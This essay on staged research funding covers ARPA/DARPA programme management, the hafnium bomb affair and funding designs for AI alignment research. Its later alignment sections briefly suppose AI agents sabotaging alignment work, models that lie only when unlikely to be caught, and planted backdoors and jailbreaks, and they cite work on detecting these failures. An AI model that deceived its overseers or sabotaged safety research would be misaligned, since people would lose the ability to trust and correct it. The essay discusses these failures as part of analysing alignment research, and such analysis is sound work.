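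None of this requires dishonesty. Suppose a manager is 80% confident that a method works, while a colleague is 20% confident. The method is tested once a year. A method that works would fail the test half the time, because the research is hard, and one that doesn't work would fail 90% of the time. After one failure, the manager's confidence should fall to 69% and the colleague's to 12%. It would take five failures in a row to bring the manager below the colleague's starting estimate of 20%, and most managers leave before the fifth test.

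A manager can be attached to a goal, such as computers that people can work with directly, or to a method of reaching it. Stubbornness about a goal is often useful, because the manager can drop one method and try another. A phase gate can expose attachment to a method, provided its test measures progress towards the goal. It is much worse at showing that the goal was a poor choice, because a team can pass every test and still produce something nobody needs.

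### One vision at ARPA's computing office

ARPA set up its computing office in 1962 to improve military command and control. J.C.R. Licklider, its first head, wanted people to work with computers interactively and strongly favoured time-sharing, in which many people use one large computer. Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, found that eight of the first nine organisations he funded were working on time-sharing.

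Time-sharing made economic sense because a mainframe's power rose with the square of its cost, according to the National Academies. Ten users who pooled their money could therefore buy a machine a hundred times as powerful as one each could afford alone, or ten times as much power per person.

But around 1960 shared machines could not support the heavy use of screens that interactive work needed. Wesley Clark, who designed computers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, opposed time-sharing because of its limitations. Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute asked Licklider for a local computer with an interactive workstation. Licklider told him to connect a display to a shared machine in Santa Monica instead, and Engelbart remembered the first year as "very unproductive".

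Time-sharing would easily have passed a gate based on the number of users, since MIT's first system eventually had 160 terminals and could serve 30 people at once. Engelbart's plan would have had a fairer chance if the gate had required someone to edit a drawing on a screen, using any computer.

Kita argues that Licklider had another goal, a network of "thinking centers" where people would share information and programs. Time-sharing suited that goal much better. A manager who seems attached to a poor method may therefore be attached to a goal that he or she has not made clear.

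The heads of the office chose their own successors. Licklider picked Ivan Sutherland, a 26-year-old expert in computer graphics, in 1964. Robert Taylor, who followed in 1966, "heartily subscribed to the Licklider vision" and promoted networking. Lawrence Roberts ran the office from 1968 to 1973, according to the Charles Babbage Institute's *Lawrence G. Roberts Interview* (1989). Telepolis recounts that Licklider then succeeded him. Between his two terms, Licklider had spent three years running Project MAC, the MIT time-sharing project he had started with ARPA's money. The project had received $25m by 1970.

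The office's Project MAC helped convince IBM and other manufacturers to pursue time-sharing, and by the mid-1970s almost every new mainframe had it. Researchers at Bell Laboratories, frustrated by the complexity of Project MAC's second system, wrote a simpler operating system, Unix. The office also built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office* credits the office with fundamental advances in graphics and AI, and describes its investments as following Licklider's vision.

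The office funded a small circle, above all MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It did not use outside peer review, and a manager with an idea usually had to convince only the head of the office and ARPA's director. Licklider looked for researchers like himself, according to Computerworld's *Happy birthday, Sputnik! (Thanks for the Internet)*. He already knew some of them well. ARPA funded AI work by Marvin Minsky, who had attended Licklider's seminar at Harvard, and John McCarthy, who had helped him develop an early time-sharing system at BBN.

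Concentrating the money let a few universities build whole systems and support students through their doctorates. But the National Academies say ARPA did little to help those students continue the same research at other universities. The results are good evidence that Licklider chose a worthwhile goal, but much weaker evidence that the office needed to fund such a small group, because ARPA never gave outsiders comparable sums to try something else.

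### How managers find and connect researchers

Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* describes managers who rely more on other people's ideas. The study draws on roughly fifty interviews about DARPA's microelectronics office between 1992 and 2008. A former office director said a good manager has "a passion for an idea", but researchers said the ideas were theirs and managers had funded and promoted them. Fuchs thinks both accounts are right. Researchers tell managers about their work in the hope of funding, so a manager can see what the work of several researchers has in common before they do.

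In the 1990s Jason Woo of UCLA showed one manager two measurements suggesting that adding germanium to silicon changed its electrical properties predictably. "Two dots don't make a program," the manager replied. Woo faxed a third measurement the next day and received a small grant. The manager also phoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who turned out to be studying the same effect, and gave him about $2m.

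DARPA then made the researchers present their work to one another at workshops, which spread knowledge that leading scientists might otherwise have kept to themselves. Such workshops can also make researchers' work more alike. A professor complained to Fuchs that the companies at a later one were "all doing the same thing". DARPA's support can make other funders more willing to pay, which helps good ideas spread but could spread a manager's mistakes too.

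Fuchs followed four technologies. Two had already reached mainstream chip production, and the industry considered the other two promising. The study is therefore much better evidence of how managers work than of how often they back the wrong idea.

### Why an idea needs a champion

An unpopular idea may need someone to keep arguing for it. One manager recalled that DARPA went back to Intel three or four times about a project before the proposal reached the board and Intel set up a division for it. IBM would not modify its computers for Project MAC, MIT's time-sharing project, so MIT bought from General Electric. A manager who took IBM's refusal as evidence against time-sharing might have given up.

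In the invented example of the yearly test, a manager with no stake in the method might reasonably stop after one failure and spend the money elsewhere. That policy would end work on half of all sound methods in their first year, so somebody has to believe in the method enough to fund a second test.

The agency still has to judge whether the idea a programme manager champions is good, and DARPA's hafnium programme shows how badly this can go wrong.

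### The hafnium bomb

The nucleus of hafnium-178 can store energy in an excited state with a half-life of 31 years. In 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine made the nuclei release that energy faster. Collins later told a DARPA panel that a golf ball full of the material would hold as much energy as ten tons of explosive. But the reported effect implied that the nuclei absorbed X-rays about a million times more readily than theory predicted, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004).

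The Jasons, the Pentagon's academic advisers, called the experiment "inconclusive, at best". A team at Argonne National Laboratory then repeated it with an X-ray beam about 100,000 times as intense and found nothing. Collins replied that aluminium in the target had blocked the X-rays that mattered. When the team removed the aluminium and again found nothing, Collins said the new target contained too little hafnium. In September 2002 the Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that the original paper should not have passed peer review.

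At the end of that year, DARPA set up a panel to study how to produce the material in quantity. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Zimmerman calls the programme's manager, Martin Stickley, "an early believer". The panel's chairman invited Collins to its first meeting but refused to invite the Argonne team, saying it would be "too disruptive". Five panel members and several other physicists asked for an independent review of the evidence before the work went further, but nine months later they still had not got one.

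In spring 2004 DARPA roughly halved the programme's two-year budget of $30m. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* reports that a House committee then directed the Pentagon to end the programme, while a Senate committee recommended cutting the $4m requested for 2005.

Zimmerman, who had commissioned the Jasons' review and campaigned against the programme, says the work continued with Energy Department money. Before a supposedly decisive experiment, he proposed controls that would have kept the experimenters from tuning their instruments to favour the result they wanted. The organisers rejected the controls and had published no results by 2007.

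The manager who backed silicon-germanium had asked for more data and found a second laboratory studying the same effect. Other laboratories looked for the hafnium effect and could not find it, yet DARPA went on to study mass production. A director judging a manager's conviction could therefore ask whether anyone without a stake in the idea has reproduced the main result, and what the manager did if attempts to reproduce it failed.

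### What can check a manager

The need for a director's approval can stop a weak thesis before launch or make the manager hedge by backing several approaches. One manager told Fuchs that it was impossible to sell a programme without three or four possible approaches. Another persuaded the director to fund six teams because nobody knew which, if any, would succeed. After launch this check is weaker, because the director has already backed the programme or may be busy elsewhere. Jack Ruina, ARPA's director when Licklider arrived, spent most of his time on missile defence and largely left him alone.

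A new director can be more demanding. In a message kept by SAILDART (1975), an archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, someone in the computing office conceded under pressure from Heilmeier that the office "is (and always has been) weak" in its links with the rest of the Defense Department. But directors can also be slow to act. In *Superbomb*, Weinberger (2006) had heard that DARPA's director, Anthony Tether, told the hafnium researchers to publish in a peer-reviewed journal if they wanted more money. By then, about five years had passed since Argonne's first negative result.

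Outside evaluators can correct false claims about results. In the hafnium case, two reviews and two experiments agreed, but nobody running the programme had to act on them. In IARPA's forecasting tournament, independent scores helped decide which teams kept their funding. Evaluators are therefore likely to be more effective if they report to someone above the manager and if everyone knows beforehand what the consequence of a bad result will be. Even then, they may test the wrong thing if the manager chose the question.

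Funding rival approaches within one programme is a good check on a manager's attachment to a method. One manager Fuchs interviewed paid IBM to develop a thick-film version of a chip material and Lincoln Laboratory to develop a thin-film one. Both worked, so it did not matter which the manager had expected to win. Licklider's office could compare much less, because nearly everyone it funded at first was working on time-sharing. Having several projects also makes weak ones easier to spot, and ARPA-E's managers intervened more when projects performed poorly. But rival projects within a programme usually share its goal, so they are unlikely to show that the goal is wrong.

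A successor from outside can cut work they don't believe in when an insider might hesitate, as Jack Schwartz did with expert systems in the late 1980s. But Schwartz also cut work that others later restored, so an outsider's judgement is not always better. A successor from inside, such as Sutherland at ARPA or Nora Ammann at ARIA, retains more knowledge of the programme and is usually more committed to its original thesis.

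Frequent turnover has another drawback. *"Imaginary Weapons," Whole Lotta Fun* (2006), a review of Weinberger's book on hafnium, quotes Tether as saying that at DARPA "no one remembers the failure", which lets the agency try again. This is useful when technology has caught up with an old idea, but it also means that someone could pitch hafnium to a manager who has never heard of the Argonne experiments. A published record of what failed, and why, would let DARPA retry old ideas with knowledge of the earlier failures.

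A stopping rule written before launch can keep a manager from explaining away bad results. For hafnium, DARPA could have ruled out paying for production work until an independent laboratory had triggered the energy release. The production panel would then never have met. DARPA also planned to show that the material could release as much energy as was needed to trigger it. William Herrmannsfeldt, one of the panel's dissenters, calculated that even if Collins's figures were right, triggering the material would take more than six times the energy released.

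Such rules are popular, but the evidence that they work is thin. Under Tether, DARPA increasingly tied funding to go/no-go reviews. For example, a programme on optical connections inside chips gave teams nine months to build working devices, then required measurable progress every six months. Fuchs found that managers still developed ideas and brought researchers together in much the same ways, but she did not measure whether the reviews led to better decisions about what to stop. The hafnium programme also ran under Tether, so an agency that is strict about milestones can still fail to enforce the most important one.

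A manager may also stop without a rule, as David Dalrymple did with ARIA's £18m award, but an agency can't rely on every manager to do the same. If the agency writes a stopping rule, someone other than the manager should decide whether the programme has met it.

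## Whether staged funding suits alignment research

A stopping rule works only if the people running a programme can recognise failure. In HACMS they could, because the hackers either took over the drone or didn't. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and much of it has no test that clear. If a programme's managers can't tell good work from bad, having a phase gate may be worse than not having one.

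### A field that disagrees about its tests

The idea of a preparadigmatic field comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued in 1962 that a young science usually has competing schools, each with its own view of which problems matter. Eventually most researchers come to share a set of problems and methods, which Kuhn called a paradigm. They can then usually agree on whether a piece of work has succeeded.

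Many alignment researchers think their field is still at the early stage. Suppose a team trains a model until it stops lying in every test the team can devise. One researcher may call this progress. Another may suspect that the model now lies only when nobody is likely to catch it. A third may think the result means little without a mathematical theory of what it is for an AI system to have goals. These researchers would judge the same programme by different criteria, and a team could meet one researcher's criteria and fail the others'.

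*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines plans to hand alignment research to AI agents. The agents might sabotage the work or fail to find a solution, but the main risk the paper identifies is that they could produce convincing research with serious errors that nobody notices, because alignment includes "fuzzy" tasks whose results are hard to check. Human researchers have to do the same tasks, so the risk applies to them too. A phase gate works well when a team has plainly found nothing, but a team with an undetected error will pass it, and its work will then look more trustworthy than before.

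However, the label doesn't fit the whole field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) point out that public benchmarks already measure many alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Two teams working on sycophancy can run the same benchmark and compare their scores, as teams looking for planted backdoors could in IARPA's TrojAI programme.

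Whether someone considers alignment as a whole preparadigmatic therefore depends partly on what they expect from future AI. If more capable systems will fail in much the same ways as today's, the field already has many of the tests it needs. If they will fail in new ways, or hide their failures, good scores on today's benchmarks are much less reassuring.

### The dispute over DARPA's reviews

The closest precedent is a dispute between computer scientists and DARPA under Anthony Tether, its director from 2001 to 2009. In May 2005, Edward Lazowska and David Patterson argued in the journal *Science* that "go/no-go" reviews every 12 to 18 months, along with more secrecy and limits on foreign researchers, discouraged universities from working with DARPA. The House Committee on Science held a hearing that month, recorded in *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005).

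DARPA's spending on computer science rose from $546m in 2001 to $583m in 2004, according to its figures, while the part going to universities fell from $214m to $123m. CRA recounts that a Pentagon advisory board also warned that DARPA's withdrawal from some of this research had left a "vacuum" in which no part of the government could lead.

William Wulf, the president of the National Academy of Engineering, told the committee that more money would not be enough. In the 1970s, ARPA had funded his own research under long-term agreements that allowed for results taking five or ten years. DARPA now wanted something to show every 12 months, which Wulf said "builds in a short-term focus" however large the budget. He added that ideas typically take about 15 years to go from laboratory to product, so any harm would take a long time to become visible.

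Tether replied that the programmes were still long. Managers asked researchers what had to be true first for an idea to work, and what had to be true next. He saw no sense in paying for the second step if the first turned out to be false. He compared the reviews to the exams a student takes on the way to a degree. DARPA also had about $150m a year for basic research. Universities received about $90m of this, typically as two- or three-year grants with few conditions. Tether cited cognitive computing, the field of the CALO office assistant, as an example of long-range work.

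He also complained that his critics never named the research that DARPA was failing to fund. The committee's chairman asked for a written answer, and Wulf suggested four areas: new approaches to computer security, reliable software, parallel computing and computers in education. These areas were broad, so they only partly answered the complaint. But researchers who can describe a breakthrough in detail beforehand need exploratory funding less.

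The reviews were probably not the main reason universities lost money. DARPA's supercomputing programme accounted for $53m of the $91m fall, as its funding for universities dropped from $67m to $14m when it moved from research to building a machine. Universities' funding for computer security fell by $16m as more of the work became classified, and Congress cancelled a programme that had paid them $11m to $12m a year.

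The reviews may still have changed what researchers proposed, and budget figures would not show that change. Fuchs found that managers kept their methods under Tether but worked with different people. Before 2001 they mostly brought together leading academics, while afterwards they focused on getting established companies to work with academics and start-ups. This fits the complaint that DARPA was moving away from exploratory university research, although frequent reviews were only one possible cause of the shift.

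Tether's successor, Regina Dugan, accepted much of the criticism. According to Lazowska and Patterson's *New Directions at DARPA* (2009), she told universities that breakthroughs do not usually come "inch-by-inch" and that go/no-go decisions on strict schedules would "not be the norm". Managers would work out with each researcher how to assess progress. Lazowska and Patterson had led the complaints, so they were not neutral about the change. But DARPA's deputy director, Ken Gabriel, went further a year after Dugan's arrival, listing the end of go/no-go reviews among the agency's main changes, according to insideHPC's *DARPA at Dugan plus one year* (2010).

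Scheduled targets did not disappear for good, as GARD's numerical targets for each phase show.

### What a bad gate costs

Wulf's side would be right if phase gates chose teams at random. In the invented programme used earlier to explain phase gates, the first phase costs £1m, the second costs £6m, and each team has a 20% chance of having a right approach. If the gate passes half of all teams at random, the expected cost per team is £1m + 0.5 × £6m, or £4m. The chance of success falls to 0.5 × 20%, or 10%, so each success costs £40m on average. This is more than the £35m with no gate, because the agency pays for every team's first phase and then drops half the teams regardless of merit.

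Most gates fall between random and perfect. A gate with accuracy *a* passes a share *a* of the right approaches and stops the same share of the wrong ones. A team then reaches the second phase with probability 0.2*a* + 0.8(1 − *a*), and the agency gets a success with probability 0.2*a*.

| Gate | Expected cost per team | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £7m | 20% | £35m |
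| 50% accurate (random) | £4m | 10% | £40m |
| 60% accurate | £3.6m | 12% | £30m |
| 77% accurate | £3m | 15% | £20m |
| Perfect | £2.2m | 20% | £11m |

The gate starts to save money at an accuracy of about 55%, but even at 60% it stops 40% of the right approaches. In a large field, the agency can make up for this by starting more teams. If only two or three groups in the world are working on an idea and the agency closes one, it may not be able to replace that group quickly, even with more money.

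A more lenient gate would avoid this. Suppose it passes every right approach and stops only the quarter of wrong ones that have an obvious flaw. Each success then costs £29m, slightly less than with the 60% gate, and the chance of success stays at 20%. An agency that doubts its own judgement should therefore stop only the teams whose ideas have clearly failed.

The case for staged funding is weaker for theoretical work, which rarely needs expensive equipment or a large engineering team later on. If the second phase costs £1m instead of £6m, a success costs £10m with no gate and £15m with a random one. The gate now has to be about 69% accurate to break even, because it can prevent less spending. Theoretical work therefore needs a more accurate gate than engineering, even though its early results are usually harder to judge.

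### How well experts judge proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on how far alignment researchers agree about one another's ideas. Experienced researchers judged which proposal was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The paper estimates that a human researcher would match the resulting labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

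A gate with 77% accuracy would be valuable in the invented programme, but the 77% figure measures how often people agree. Nobody yet knows which of the proposals would lead to useful research. If two judges make independent mistakes and each picks the better proposal 87% of the time, they will agree about 77% of the time. Two judges who share a mistaken theory could agree just as often while doing no better than chance. The experts made this kind of shared error when they dismissed the vehicle armour that DARPA later funded.

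The 77% also comes from relatively clear cases. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the labels the researchers gave with strong confidence. This is sensible for building a reliable benchmark, but a programme manager can't leave out the proposals that divide the experts. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also doubted that the judges had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

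*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), which is not specifically about AI safety, suggests how hard close cases can be to judge. Three graduate students with experience of reviewing papers compared 60 pairs of proposals, each pairing one written by a language model with one from a published paper. Each kind won 25 times, with 10 ties. The three judges were unanimous only 5% to 12% of the time, compared with 11% if each had chosen at random between the first proposal, the second and a tie. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because when two proposals are about equally good, it matters little which one an agency funds.

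A phase gate has one advantage over all these comparisons because the team has done some work by then. A year of results can reveal a lot about a new way to detect deception, but it may reveal much less about a new mathematical definition of deception, whose value depends on what other people build with it.

### Measurable failures and theory

AI can already do some alignment research where there are good tests. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten failures in language models without much loss of general ability. The agents' best methods reduced the failures significantly. These methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the original.

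The same paper compares the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat the researchers', and giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. A single attempt of up to eight hours is a poor guide to what those researchers could do in a year. Still, a public agency that offered £6m for a better sycophancy score might be paying people for work that AI agents could do far more cheaply.

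Annual gates would also be too slow for research like this, because a team can try many methods in a month. ARIA's eight-week cybersecurity cycles suit it much better.

ARIA has also funded research of nearly the opposite kind. Vanessa Kosoy, at the non-profit ALTER, led one of ARIA's Safeguarded AI theory projects, "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". Kosoy's wider agenda is to develop a mathematical theory of agents that learn, in the hope of eventually proving that an AI system will serve its user's goals. One obstacle is that standard theories often assume the agent's list of possible worlds includes the real one, but no computer could hold a complete description of a world that contains the computer itself. Kosoy and others have therefore looked for guarantees that don't need this assumption.

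Such work can be tested strictly in one respect, because other mathematicians can check a proof, but they can't easily check whether the theorem is about the right thing. A flawless proof might concern agents so unlike real AI systems that no developer can use it. A proof might also look useless for ten years and then supply the definition that everyone needed. Kosoy's project is one of the seven theory projects that ARIA now lists as closed.

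### Testing what a team has learned

Gates can test performance or learning. A team passes a performance gate if its system reaches a certain score. In sycophancy research, the team might need a method that halves the rate at which a model endorses users' mistakes, with outsiders measuring that rate on questions the team has never seen. To pass a learning gate, the team must answer a question that affects what it should do next, even if the answer is no.

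Suppose a theorist hopes to prove that a certain kind of agent will always let its user switch it off. After a year, the theorist might have a proof for simple cases, or a counterexample showing that the idea fails even there. The counterexample would count as a failure at a performance gate but as a good result at a learning gate, although the agency would probably still stop funding that approach. Researchers facing a learning gate would therefore have less reason to hide bad news, especially if the agency let them spend the remaining money on a new question.

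Tether described his reviews as learning gates, which tested whether an idea's first assumption was true. Wulf described them as performance gates, which required a product every year. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a manager may begin by asking whether an idea works and then, as a deadline approaches, treat "we don't know yet" as a no. In exploratory research, "we don't know yet" will often be the correct answer after 12 months, so an agency has to decide beforehand how to respond. If continuing costs little, as it usually does in theoretical work, the sensible default is to continue.

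Learning gates are easier to fudge, though, because almost any competent team learns something in a year. The hypothetical interpretability team that produced thirty papers but failed its Heilmeier exam did too. To prevent fudging, the team could write down at the start its main question and an answer that would make it give up. A sceptic from outside the programme could then judge whether the team had found that answer. Someone who already doubts the approach is more likely to notice when a team has replaced its original question with an easier one.

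The agency could pay a second team to look for mistakes in the first team's argument before funding any work that depends on it, though some errors could still go undetected. Red teams do something similar for software, but failing to find errors in a conceptual argument is weaker evidence that the argument is sound than a failed attack on a drone is that the drone is secure.

### The Alignment Project

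The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has used a different design for public funding. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, gave grants of £50,000 to £1m instead of building one programme around a manager's thesis. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27m, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and ARIA, which has therefore paid for both designs.

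More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and team quality. It shortlisted 101, then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the final 60, which are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

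The 60 projects don't all depend on the same view of alignment. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training algorithm whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which might make the resulting models easier to predict. An experiment can show whether it does. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. It is much harder to say what result would prove their approach wrong. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

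Spreading money like this makes sense when experts disagree about the basic problem, because the agency doesn't have to decide who is right. It also gives theorists time to work without having to demonstrate something every year. AISI has announced no phase gates, but it offers grantees computing power and advice from its own researchers, so its staff can still follow the work.

The design puts most of the hard judgement at the start. AISI rejected about seven of every eight applications before asking for a full proposal, when it knew least about them. If experts' early judgement is poor, this first round may have lost more good ideas than later gates would have. AISI could have reduced this risk by awarding some small grants by lottery among applications that met its basic standards.

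A single round of grants also provides no larger second stage for projects that do well. In February 2026 AISI said applications for another round would open that summer. By August, AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A project that has discovered something important will therefore have to compete for new money elsewhere, on the same terms as one that has discovered nothing. Reserving part of the £27m for follow-on grants would have let AISI use what it learned from the first grants.
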